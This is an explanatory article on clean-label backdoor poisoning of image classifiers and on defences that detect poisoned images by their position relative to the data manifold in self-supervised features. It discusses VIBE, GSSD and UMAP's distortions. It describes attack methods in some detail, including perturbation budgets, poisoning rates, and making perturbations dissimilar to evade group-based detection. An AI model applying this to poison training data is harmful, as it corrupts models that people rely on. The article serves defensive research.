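# Manifold assumptions in backdoor defence: when clean-label poisoned images leave the data manifold and how manifold learning can expose them

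## What are clean-label backdoors and data manifolds?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for the case where a firm outsources training. Later work considered a weaker attacker who can only supply some of the training data.

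In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker alters training images but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. The changes needed for the attack may be large enough to push the altered images off this manifold. If so, a defender can look for images that lie off it and delete them before training. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, use this idea in the preprocessing step of a defence called VIBE.

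### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes such as airplane and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any picture with a small black-and-white square in the corner "airplane". The square is the trigger and airplane is the target class. In a poisoned-label attack, the attacker takes pictures of other things, such as frogs and trucks, stamps the square on them and relabels them "airplane". The square is the only thing these pictures share that could explain the label, so the model learns to associate the square with "airplane". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019),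 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted a working backdoor of this kind with only about 75 images, 0.15% of the training set.

A frog labelled "airplane" looks wrong to anyone who sees it, which is a problem for the attacker. Turner and colleagues used a deliberately crude check to show how exposed such images are. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set containing 100 poisoned ones, and ranked the images by how badly the classifier's prediction fitted the label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

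A clean-label attacker alters only images of airplanes and leaves their labels unchanged. Stamping the square on some of these images barely works by itself. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of a class, 1,250 images, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. A model can already recognise an airplane by its wings and fuselage, so the square adds little. Turner and colleagues therefore also altered the airplane itself, enough to make it hard for a model to classify but not enough to make a person doubt the label. With that change, the attack passed 50% success on half the classes with only 75 images. A geometric defence is mainly meant to detect this extra alteration rather than the square.

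The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered, but papers report it differently. Turner and colleagues give percentages of a single class, so their 25% is a poisoning rate of 2.5%. Sabolić and colleagues use the same 2.5% for their clean-label tests but count it over the whole set. A clean-label attack on one CIFAR-10 class cannot exceed 10%, because each class has only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Altering all of them would reveal the attack. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of a class, the model relied so completely on the trigger that it got the whole class wrong without it.

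Two further numbers describe the trained model. Clean accuracy (ACC) is its accuracy on untouched test images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Writing f for the model, T(x) for image x with the trigger added, y for the true class and t for the target class:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

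A defender wants this score to be low. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits the condition y ≠ t. If the target class is airplane, a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor would then score around 10%, because a tenth of the test images are airplanes. With the condition, the same classifier would score close to zero, though seldom exactly zero, because it will occasionally mistake a bird for an airplane.

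A backdoor can be hard to detect from a model's accuracy. Sabolić and colleagues report that an undefended classifier trained on untouched CIFAR-10 reached an ACC of 95.0%. After a clean-label attack on 2.5% of the training set, with airplane as the target class, ACC was 94.9% and ASR was 99.9%. The drop of 0.1 percentage points in ACC is too small to serve as a warning, yet the model would classify about 8,990 of the 9,000 test images from other classes as airplanes once they carried the trigger.

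### Who controls what

The attacker in this setting supplies some of the training images but cannot control what happens next. This is realistic because, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, people build large datasets by scraping material from anonymous, unverified sources on the web. An outsider can put corrupted images online and wait for a crawler to collect them.

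The defender receives the whole collection and trains the model on it. Some of the images may be altered, but the defender does not know which ones, how many, or what the trigger looks like. Many defences also assume that the defender has a small set of images known to be clean. Sabolić and colleagues object that such a set may not exist in practice, and VIBE does not use one.

Turner and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most people use standard ones, and has access to similar data. The attacker never sees the defender's trained model, so has to design the alterations on a substitute. When they gave the attacker a different dataset and architecture to work from, the attack was weaker but still worked. In neither case does the attacker know which defence will be used. An attack designed with that knowledge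 is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test of a defence.

### The manifold hypothesis

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Almost all points in that space look like coloured static, so choosing values at random, even over a lifetime, would be very unlikely to produce a recognisable image of a frog.

If a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture of the letter A is rotated and enlarged by varying amounts, each version is a different point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but two numbers, the angle and the size, are enough to identify it. The pictures therefore lie on a two-dimensional sheet that curves through the larger space. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that many kinds of real-world data similarly lie on or near a region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This remains a hypothesis, and it does not require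 the region to be connected. Images of frogs and images of trucks may well lie on separate sheets.

Given a manifold M, the off-manifold distance of a point x is the distance from x to the nearest point of M:

dist(x, M) = min ‖x − m‖, taken over all points m in M

A circle of radius 1 in the plane is a simple example of a manifold. It is one-dimensional, since a single angle fixes a position on it, while the plane around it has two dimensions. If a point at (1, 0) moves 0.3 straight outward, it reaches (1.3, 0). The nearest point on the circle is still (1, 0), so its off-manifold distance is 0.3. If it instead moves 0.3 along the circle, it reaches roughly (0.955, 0.296). It is then almost as far from where it started, but its off-manifold distance is zero. A detector that measures only off-manifold distance will catch the outward move but will miss a move along the circle of any length,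 so the direction of an attacker's alteration matters more to a defender than its size.

The circle also shows why a simpler test, measuring distance from the average, fails. The average of all the points on the circle is its centre, (0, 0), which is one unit away from every one of them. A detector using this test would rate the centre as the most normal point, even though it is farther from the circle than any other point inside it.

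Nobody can write down M for photographs, so a defender must approximate the true distance using a sample of points from M. The simplest approximation is the distance to the nearest other images in the sample. This works better the more densely the sample covers the manifold. With 100 evenly spaced points on the circle, every point on the circle is within about 0.03 of a sample point, so a stray at distance 0.3 stands out. With only 10, a legitimate point halfway between two sample points is 0.31 from the nearest, slightly more than the stray's distance of 0.3.

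Poisoning complicates detection because the defender's sample includes the poisoned points. If an attacker plants twenty points close together around (1.3, 0), each has nineteen near neighbours, so none looks isolated. The defender can then detect their distance from the circle only by examining them as a group. VIBE's preprocessing step therefore removes whole groups of images.

Local density can also stand in for distance from the manifold. A defence fits a statistical model to the data and treats images in low-density regions as suspect. *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) does this separately for each class. This approach can wrongly flag unusual clean images, such as a rare airplane photographed from a strange angle, because they also lie in low-density regions. A third option is reconstruction error. A model trained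 to rebuild natural images from a compressed description should rebuild natural images well and off-manifold ones badly, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction serves as the distance. *DEFUSE* (2026) uses a version of this to flag inputs that carry a trigger. It regenerates an image from a network's internal description of it, then compares the two images by their meaning rather than pixel by pixel.

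### Feature space

So far the points have been raw pixel values, but distances between these are a poor guide to how natural an image looks. Shifting a photograph of a frog two pixels to the left changes many of its 3,072 values, yet the picture looks just as natural. Defenders therefore usually measure distances between features. A neural network processes an image in stages, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced just before the final decision is the image's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. In a ResNet-18, the mid-sized image network that VIBE uses for its main experiments, the vector has 512 entries. The same image can be off the manifold in one network's feature space and on it in another's, so "off-manifold" means little unless the feature space is specified.

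Supervised features come from a network trained to predict the labels. This is a problem for a defender because the attacker's poisoned images influence those features. If many training images labelled "airplane" carry a square in the corner, the network predicts the labels better by treating the square as evidence of an airplane, and the trigger becomes part of the feature space in which the defender hopes to measure.

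Self-supervised training learns features from the images alone, without labels, so it does not teach the network to associate the square with the word "airplane". Contrastive learning, a common method, makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. Other methods hide part of an image and train the network to fill it in. Sabolić and colleagues use self-supervised training for VIBE's feature network, and they train it on the poisoned dataset itself because the defender has no other.

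Features learned without labels are still vulnerable to backdoors. *DEFUSE* addresses attackers who slip poisoned images into the unlabelled training data. The VIBE paper cites several such attacks and says they typically succeed less often than attacks on supervised learning.

### Neighbour graphs and UMAP

Once every image has a feature vector, a defender can approximate the shape of the manifold by joining each image to its k closest neighbours, where k is a small number. A computer stores the resulting k-nearest-neighbour graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every image and a 1 wherever two images are joined. For CIFAR-10 with k = 10, the graph joins at most 500,000 of about 1.25 billion possible pairs.

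The graph keeps only short distances because, on a curved surface, a straight-line distance is close to the distance along the surface only when the points are near each other. With k = 2, the 100 evenly spaced points on the circle are linked in a ring. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart in a straight line, but the path between them along the links has 50 steps and a length of about 3.14, the distance around the half-circle. A community is a group of points with many links to each other and few to the rest, and a clump of off-manifold images should form one.

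People often want to look at such a graph, and a common tool for drawing it is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which turns high-dimensional points into dots on a page. The method that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe begins with the k-nearest-neighbour graph and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. For a neighbour at distance d the weight is

w = exp( −(d − ρ) / σ )

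where ρ is the distance to the point's closest neighbour, and the program picks σ separately for each point so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. Two points may each list the other as a neighbour, with weights a and b, and UMAP merges these into a + b − ab. It then scatters dots on the page, pulls linked dots together according to their weights, pushes randomly chosen dots apart, and repeats this with smaller and smaller steps.

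Subtracting ρ makes distances in the picture unreliable. Suppose k = 4 and a point in a crowded region has neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting ρ = 0.1 leaves 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which give weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. An isolated point with neighbours at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 gets the same four weights, because subtracting ρ = 10.0 leaves the same four numbers. The second point is a hundred times farther from its nearest neighbour, yet UMAP still gives that link a weight of 1 and may well draw the point at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

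A related problem occurs when poisoned images form a tight group. If all their nearest neighbours are also poisoned, and no clean image has a poisoned image among its nearest neighbours, then no link connects the group to the clean images. The weighted graph is therefore the same whether the gap between them is 2 units wide or 200.

McInnes and colleagues built in the rescaling deliberately, because their theory assumes that data lie evenly over the manifold. UMAP stretches or shrinks distances around each point until the data fit that assumption. They also say that UMAP arguably preserves more of the large-scale layout than t-SNE, an older competing method. Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, agree but warn that the relative sizes of clusters in a UMAP plot mean nothing and that the distances between them probably mean nothing either. With a small k, the plot can show clusters in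 pure noise, and two runs with identical settings can differ. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that practitioners frequently infer relationships between clusters from these plots anyway. A separate patch of poisoned images on a UMAP plot is a good reason to measure the gap in the original feature space, where distances have not been rescaled.

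## Why would a clean-label attack push images off the manifold?

Sabolić and colleagues expect clean-label poison to lie off the manifold. In their view such an attack fails unless the attacker perturbs the images substantially, and perturbations of that size carry the images away from natural data in a self-supervised feature space. To support a defence that removes whole groups of images, the argument needs four premises:

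1. A correctly labelled image teaches a model little about a trigger unless the image is hard to classify without it.
2. Making an image that hard to classify takes a strong alteration.
3. The alteration moves the image's features away from the manifold and not merely along it.
4. The altered images move in a similar way, so they end up together as a group.

Each premise can fail while the others hold.

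### What a correctly labelled image teaches

A classifier gives every image a probability for each class, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability p of the image's label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, the gradient with respect to the network's score for that label has size 1 − p. If the network already gives the label "airplane" a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9, ninety times as large. Training on an easily recognised airplane image with a square in its corner therefore changes the network very little, including its response to the square.

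Turner and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why stamping squares on otherwise unaltered airplanes barely works. Their most direct evidence is the loss during training. They made 300 of the 5,000 automobile images harder to classify and added the trigger. The network fitted these images about as well as clean ones, and often better. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training, because the network had learned to recognise the trigger and not the cars.

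An attacker can skip the step of making images harder to classify, but must then poison more of them. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added one faint pattern across the whole of each poisoned image. They used a gradual brightening from left to right for handwritten digits and faint vertical stripes for traffic signs. Later papers call this attack SIG. With the digit 4 as the target, it succeeded 23% of the time when they altered 20% of the class, 67% at 30% and 69% at 40%. Below 20%, the success rate fell quickly for all targets. Barni and colleagues note that attacks with false labels need only 1–4% of samples to be corrupted. Each correctly labelled image may teach the network very little, so the attack needs one or two thousand of them in the handwritten-digit set, which has about 6,000 training images per class.

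SIG also works on photographs. Sabolić and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.0% on CIFAR-10 with no defence, while the corner square of Turner and colleagues barely worked on its own with the same share of the data poisoned. The comparison is loose because the networks and training differ, but the triggers are also very different. The square covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, while SIG's stripes cover all of them and may well make the airplane itself harder to recognise. If they do, SIG meets the first premise by accident.

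### How strong the alteration has to be

Turner and colleagues tried two ways of making images harder to classify. One uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a classifier go wrong. For an image x with label y, the altered image x′ is the one that solves

maximise L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss of a separate classifier that the attacker has already trained, and ε limits the size of the change. With ε = 300, on pixel values from 0 to 255, every altered image that they inspected still fitted its label. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 300 is a change of 5.4 levels per value, or about 2% of the range.

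Larger changes made the attack stronger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry compared several limits on the size of the change, ε, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work. They used airplane as the target class and 75 poisoned images. The square alone had almost no success. With ε at 600 or 1,200, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. But 600 occasionally produced an image that looked mislabelled, and 1,200 visibly distorted the images. An attacker therefore has reason to make large changes, limited mainly by the risk that a person will inspect the images.

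The other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. The attacker finds a latent vector z₁ that roughly reproduces the airplane and a vector z₂ that roughly reproduces an image of another class, say a bird. Writing G for the generator, the poisoned image is

x′ = G( (1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂ )

before the attacker adds the trigger. With τ = 0.2 the image has moved a fifth of the way towards the bird. In tests on the deer class, values of τ below 0.2 did no better than the trigger alone. Across the ten classes, τ = 0.2 gave clear gains over the trigger alone, mostly at 75 and 300 poisoned images, though the adversarial perturbations did better still.

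Both methods make images harder to classify, but adversarial perturbation produces the stronger attack. Turner and colleagues suggest that interpolation blurs an image until it contains little evidence for any class. A network can then fit the label with only a weak association between trigger and airplane, which is not enough to change its prediction when the trigger appears on a sharp photograph of a frog at test time. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a trigger response strong enough to override it. They tested this explanation by adding random noise to dog images before stamping them with the trigger, and found that a little noise helped the attack but too much made it fail. The first premise is therefore slightly too loose, because the image must be hard to classify but still contain clear features for the trigger to outweigh.

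In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separately tested the two components of their clean-label attack, CLBA. Its trigger is an overlay with no visible patch. Adversarial noise covers most of the image, and a "shortcut" in the upper left corner adds a faint pattern that makes altered images easy to tell from clean ones. They altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and also measured two losses. The loss of a cleanly trained network on the altered images is high when they are hard to classify. The loss of a small two-layer network trained to tell altered images from clean ones is low when the overlay leaves an obvious common mark.

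| Overlay | Largest change per pixel value | Loss of clean network | Loss when separating altered from clean | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pattern | 16 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 16 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Adversarial noise computed per image | 16 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut alone | 16 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| CLBA (noise and shortcut) | 16 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
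| One random pattern | 32 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |

Yu and colleagues include test images of the target class in their score, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10%, and the weak random pattern's 12% is barely higher. Doubling the pattern's strength raised the score to 99%. This is good evidence for a link between strength and success, since the stronger pattern also raised the clean network's loss from 2.40 to 6.28. It also shows that a strong enough pattern can work without careful design. CLBA gets nearly the same result at half the strength, so a well-designed attack can alter the images less.

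Whether a change is "strong" also depends on how it is measured. The stripes that Barni and colleagues added to traffic signs look faint, with a height of 20 brightness levels, but summed over a 32-by-32 colour image they come to a distance of about 784, more than twice the 300 that Turner and colleagues allowed. The limit for CLBA is 16 levels, the same limit that Sabolić and colleagues used when they reproduced the adversarial attack for their tests. None of these changes looks large, so if clean-label attacks alter images strongly, they must do so in the features.

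Another result supports the second premise less than it appears to. Yu and colleagues reran the attack of Turner and colleagues with every change limited to 16 levels, and its ASR fell from 96% to 23%. The limit applied to the square as well as the rest of the image, in training and at test time. Turner and colleagues had already found that using a faint square at test time greatly lowers the ASR. Wherever the faint square scored above 20%, showing the same trained model the full-strength square raised the rate to essentially 100%. Much of the fall could therefore come from the weaker trigger.

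### Away from the manifold or along it

An image can change a lot and still stay on the manifold, just as a point can move far around a circle without leaving it. GAN interpolation does this by design. The outputs of the generator G form a learned approximation of the data manifold, with at most as many dimensions as the latent vector has entries. An interpolated airplane is one of those outputs, so it lies exactly on the learned manifold until the attacker adds the trigger. Its label still looks correct to a person. The third premise therefore does not follow from the clean-label condition and needs separate evidence for each kind of attack.

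The learned manifold is only an approximation, so a defender may still be able to detect the interpolated images. A generator of this kind is continuous, so as τ goes from 0 to 1 its outputs trace an unbroken path from airplane to bird. If natural airplanes and natural birds lie on separate sheets, the path has to cross the gap between them, and images in the gap belong to neither sheet. The blurriness that Turner and colleagues noticed is consistent with this. It is an open question whether an image a fifth of the way along the path is far enough off the manifold to detect. The VIBE experiments do not test this, because Sabolić and colleagues built their version of the attack with adversarial perturbations rather than interpolation.

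Adversarial perturbations fit the premise better, though not perfectly. Turner and colleagues computed theirs on classifiers trained to resist such perturbations, because the resulting changes look more like features of other classes as ε grows. An airplane image that acquires the outline of a bird has moved at least partly towards natural images of birds. Perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier look less like any object. The choice of classifier made little difference to the attack's success at ε = 300 but a large difference at 600. An attacker therefore has some control over the direction in which images move, and the attack that moves them towards another class is not obviously weaker.

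For SIG and CLBA, the premise is plausible in pixel space, since few photographs of airplanes contain regular stripes or fine-grained noise. In feature space, it depends on the network. The attacker computes adversarial noise to mislead a classifier trained with labels, so a network trained without labels could in principle give the altered image nearly the same features as the original. Sabolić and colleagues' plots show altered images lying apart from the rest for all three attacks, but this result covers only those attacks and that feature network.

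### Why false labels allow faint triggers

In a poisoned-label attack, the attacker does not need to make the image harder to classify. A frog labelled "airplane" is already as hard as possible to classify as its label, because everything in the picture except the trigger indicates another class. Only the trigger can explain the label, so a small or faint one is enough, and the attacker can leave the rest of the image unchanged.

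A three-by-three square changes at most 27 of an image's 3,072 values, and self-supervised training never uses the false label, so the stamped frog's features should barely move and should stay among those of the other frogs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* presents the extreme case, a backdoor that corrupts only labels. Because that attack changes no training image, no measure of distance between images could find it.

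This is only an expectation about typical attacks. A poisoned-label attacker could use a conspicuous trigger, and a self-supervised network may react strongly to a small, high-contrast square. The feature space also matters. Abbasi and colleagues write that images with a BadNets-style patch merge into the target class in deep feature space. That would make sense for the features of a classifier that has learned the backdoor, where the stamped frog would sit on the manifold among airplanes. In self-supervised features, it should still be on the manifold, but among frogs.

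### The opposite claim

Abbasi and colleagues also describe clean-label and feature-collision poisons as "crafted to sit on or near the legitimate data manifold". This seems to directly contradict VIBE, in which Sabolić and colleagues say that clean-label attacks shift images away from the manifold.

Much of the conflict comes from grouping two kinds of attack together. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker alters an image until its features nearly match those of one chosen image from another class, while it still looks like its own class to a person. A classifier trained on the altered image then tends to mislabel the chosen image. The basic version has no trigger. Its geometry is also the opposite of that in Turner and colleagues' attack, because the attacker deliberately moves the altered image towards a natural point in feature space.

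Guo (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, more usefully divides clean-label attacks into those with a strong purpose-made trigger, those that use feature collision, and those that suppress the features by which a network recognises the class. SIG has a purpose-made trigger, and Turner and colleagues' attack suppresses class features. The VIBE claim is about attacks like these two, while the survey's wording fits feature collision much better. The evidence that Abbasi and colleagues give straight after their claim is about detecting poisons from feature collision and from a closely related attack, which surrounds the chosen image with several poisoned ones.

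Some real disagreement remains over the attack of Turner and colleagues. Abbasi and colleagues count it as clean-label, so their sentence covers it as written, but they cite no measurement of where its images lie. VIBE has the better case on this attack because Sabolić and colleagues at least looked at the features. In the earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues accept that a filter might flag the altered images as outliers, and aim only to make the labels look right to anyone who inspects them.

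VIBE's claim is also broader than its evidence, which comes from three attacks. These don't include Narcissus, which Abbasi and colleagues name as a clean-label attack designed to hide in feature space. According to Yu and colleagues, the Narcissus attacker chooses a trigger that raises a substitute network's confidence in the target class. The trigger becomes strong evidence for "airplane", so the attacker does not have to suppress the airplane underneath, and the first premise does not apply. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Narcissus reached an ASR of 92% with 1% of the data poisoned, but this required a magnified trigger at test time. Under the limit of 16 levels, it reached only 50%. Checking where its images fall in self-supervised feature space would be a fair test of VIBE's general claim, since the altered airplanes could look like unusually typical airplanes.

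### Whether the images move together

A group-based defence will find nothing if the poisoned images scatter, however far they move off the manifold. They are likely to form a group because a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the poisoned images must share something the network can learn. SIG adds the same pattern to each one. Turner and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image, so only the square is certain to be the same.

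Yu and colleagues give this a mathematical form. They prove an upper bound on how often the backdoor fails, and the bound is small when three conditions hold: the overlay fools a cleanly trained network, it acts as a shortcut, and it is similar from image to image. They express the similarity as a number λ ≥ 1, which satisfies

Pr[ P(x) ∈ A, given y ≠ t ] ≤ λ · Pr[ P(x) ∈ A, given y = t ]

for every set A of possible overlays, where P(x) is the overlay for image x and t is the target class. In words, no kind of overlay may be much more common on other classes than on the target class, where the network learned it. If every image gets the same overlay, λ is 1, and the bound gets worse as λ grows.

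The measurements in the table partly agree with this. On this measure, a network that separated altered images from clean ones no better than chance would have a loss of about 1.39. Adversarial noise computed per image scores 1.27, so the small network could barely separate the two, and the attack mostly failed. CLBA scores 0.001 and succeeds. This doesn't mean a defender could detect CLBA as easily, because the small network was trained with labels showing which images were altered, and a defender has no such labels.

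The conditions are also sufficient for success but not necessary. When Yu and colleagues doubled the limit on per-image adversarial noise to 32 levels, its attack success rate rose to about 80%, even though the noise still varied a lot between images. They point out that an attacker could deliberately reduce the similarity to avoid detection and compensate through the other two conditions. Another attack in their comparison, which uses a neural network to generate a different trigger for each image, reached 70% within the limit of 16 levels.

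A small example shows how much a neighbour graph depends on whether the poisoned images move in the same direction. Suppose the airplane images lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and the attacker moves every fourth one off the line by a distance h. If they all move in the same direction, neighbouring poisoned images remain 4 units apart, while the nearest clean image is √(1 + h²) away. Once h exceeds about 3.9, the two nearest neighbours of a poisoned image (except near the ends of the line) are both poisoned, and the group separates from the line. If each one instead moves the same distance at right angles to all the others, as random directions nearly are in a space of 512 dimensions, neighbouring poisoned images are √(16 + 2h²) apart, which is always farther than the nearest clean image. Each poisoned image then keeps clean images as its nearest neighbours however large h becomes,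 and no separate group forms.

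## Where do poisoned images land in self-supervised features?

The year before VIBE, Sabolić and colleagues looked at where images poisoned by several backdoor attacks fall in a feature space learned without labels, and found two patterns. In non-disruptive poisoning, an altered image keeps almost the same features as the original, so a frog stamped with a trigger stays near other frog images. In disruptive poisoning, the altered images move away from natural images of every class. Either way, the poisoned images end up far from clean images of the target class, even though they carry its label. GSSD (generative self-supervised defence), which is built on this observation, estimates how the features of each class are distributed and looks for images that don't fit.

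### Learning features without labels

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared features learned with and without labels. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and, separately, with Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. When the model was trained with labels, the poisoned images formed their own tight cluster in its features under both attacks. Training had tied the trigger to the target label, even in the label-consistent attack, where every label is correct.

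Training without labels does not reward the model for linking the trigger to the target label. Both teams used SimCLR, a contrastive method that heavily crops and recolours images. Huang and colleagues argue that these distortions also damage the trigger, making it hard to learn.

Huang and colleagues' defence, DBD, trains a feature network without labels, fits a classifier on top, and keeps only the labels that the classifier fits easily. It cut the success rate of a label-consistent attack to 0.34%. When they trained the feature network with labels instead and changed nothing else, the success rate was 98.5%.

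GSSD also depends on label-free features against some attacks. Against Blend, which mixes a faint cartoon picture into each image, replacing SimCLR's features with supervised ones raised the attack success rate from 0.77% to 76.4%. Against BadNets, the same change raised it only to 6%, but accuracy fell from 91.7% to 75.1%. Sabolić and colleagues found that supervised features worked about as well as SimCLR's against WaNet, which warps images slightly.

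### What the plots and distances show

In the GSSD paper's UMAP plot for BadNets on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images are scattered among their original classes. In the plot for the label-consistent attack, the poisoned images lie apart from the natural images. UMAP distorts distances, so the second plot cannot show how wide the gap is.

Sabolić and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between an image's features before and after adding the BadNets trigger. The trigger moved an image very little compared with the distances between different images, whether from the same class or different classes. An image with the trigger remained much more similar to its original class than to the target class.

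A small movement is enough to rule out a large departure from the manifold. If z is the feature vector of the clean image, z′ that of the stamped image and M the manifold, then

dist(z′, M) ≤ dist(z, M) + ‖z′ − z‖

If a clean image lies on the manifold, poisoning cannot take it farther from the manifold than the distance it moves in feature space. Sabolić and colleagues report this distance only for BadNets. Measuring it for label-consistent images would show how far they move, but not whether they leave the manifold, since they could move along it.

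Huang and colleagues give some reason to doubt the label-consistent plot. In their own plot of SimCLR features, drawn with t-SNE, label-consistent images lie close to clean images of their true class. The drawing tool is probably not the explanation, since t-SNE also tries to keep neighbours together and should show a well-separated group as a separate patch. Both teams limited the adversarial noise to 16 brightness levels, but other settings differed:

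| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Sabolić and colleagues (GSSD) |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Cat | Airplane |
| Trigger | One 2-by-2 square | A 3-by-3 pattern in each corner |
| Length of SimCLR training | 1,000 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Random blurring during training | Yes | No |

The blurring may well matter most, because it removes some of the fine adversarial noise that helps the network match SimCLR's two distorted copies of an image when it survives in both. Random cropping is also less likely to remove all four copies of the trigger than to remove a single one. Training on the same poisoned images with and without blur would test the blurring explanation, but neither paper reports that comparison.

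The later VIBE plots support the GSSD result. For these plots, Sabolić and colleagues used All4One instead of SimCLR, and label-consistent images again lay apart. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one SimCLR program caused the result, although the two papers share authors and attack settings.

### Estimating a density for each class

GSSD uses numbers instead of plots. It first trains a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on the whole poisoned dataset, ignoring the labels. It then groups the feature vectors by given label and fits a separate density model to each class. The density is higher where a class has more feature vectors.

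Each density model is a normalizing flow, a reversible function g that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple bell curve. If u = g(z), the density at z is

p(z) = p(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|

Here p(u) is the height of the bell curve at u, and the determinant measures how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. For example, the one-dimensional function g(z) = (z − 3)/0.5 stretches distances by a factor of 2 everywhere. At z = 3, u is 0 and the bell curve's height is about 0.40, so the density is 0.80. At z = 5, u is 4 and the density is about 0.00027. A real flow can stretch some regions more than others, so it can fit a curved or lopsided cloud of points.

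The flows in GSSD are small, with two reversible steps each. Training adjusts a flow's parameters θ to maximise the average log-density of the class's own feature vectors:

L(θ_y, D_y) = average of log p_y(z), taken over all z in D_y

D_y contains every image *labelled* y, including the poisoned ones. The flow for the target class therefore learns the poisoned images as part of that class, and the two tests below exploit this.

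Sabolić and colleagues fit such models to self-supervised features rather than raw pixels because earlier research found that density models of pixels may give high densities to images unlike their training data. A smooth, simple picture can receive a high density whatever it shows, because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Self-supervised features depend more on an image's content, so a low density in feature space is more likely to mean that the content is unusual.

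When an ordinary classifier replaced the flows, it could not find the target class, probably because a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1. An image far from every class still has to receive a high probability for at least one of them, whereas separate densities can all be low.

### Finding the poisoned class

GSSD looks first for non-disruptive poisoning. In a BadNets attack on 10% of CIFAR-10, about half the images labelled "airplane" are really frogs, trucks and so on. The airplane flow has to give these a reasonable density, so it also gives a reasonable density to ordinary frogs and trucks. No other flow has had the same training. The score for class y is the average log-density that its flow gives to all images labelled as something else:

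S_ND(y) = average of log p_y(z), taken over all z not labelled y

GSSD flags a class if this score exceeds 0.6. The exact threshold matters little for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where GSSD picked out the airplane class at every value tried between 0.4 and 0.8, with poisoning rates from 1% to 20%.

The test for disruptive poisoning asks whether a class contains many images that fit no other class at all. A clean airplane already has a low density under the bird flow, but a displaced airplane should have a much lower one. For an image labelled y, GSSD takes the highest density that any other class gives it:

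v(z) = max p_c(z), taken over all classes c ≠ y

It then draws a histogram of v for each class. In a clean class the values form one hump. For the label-consistent attack, the airplane class has two, with the poisoned images close to zero. GSSD cuts the histogram at its lowest point between the humps and computes

S_D(y) = (number of images labelled y with v below the cut) / (number of images labelled y)

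If this share exceeds 5%, GSSD treats the class as disruptively poisoned. (One sentence in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the reported results only make sense this way.)

### How many images move

Sabolić and colleagues varied the 5% threshold for flagging a class to check that the exact value was not critical, and their results allow a rough estimate of how many poisoned images were displaced. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the label-consistent attack alters 1,250 of the 5,000 airplanes. GSSD still flagged the airplane class with the threshold at 20%, so more than 1,000 airplanes fell below the cut. It flagged no other class even with the threshold at 1%, so fewer than 50 images fell below the cut in each of those classes. If clean airplanes behave like images in the other classes, at least 950 of the 1,250 poisoned images, about three-quarters, were displaced.

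At a poisoning rate of 0.65%, the attack alters 325 airplane images, or 6.5% of the class. GSSD flagged the class at a threshold of 5% but not at 10%, which is the result we would expect if most of the poisoned images were displaced and few clean ones were.

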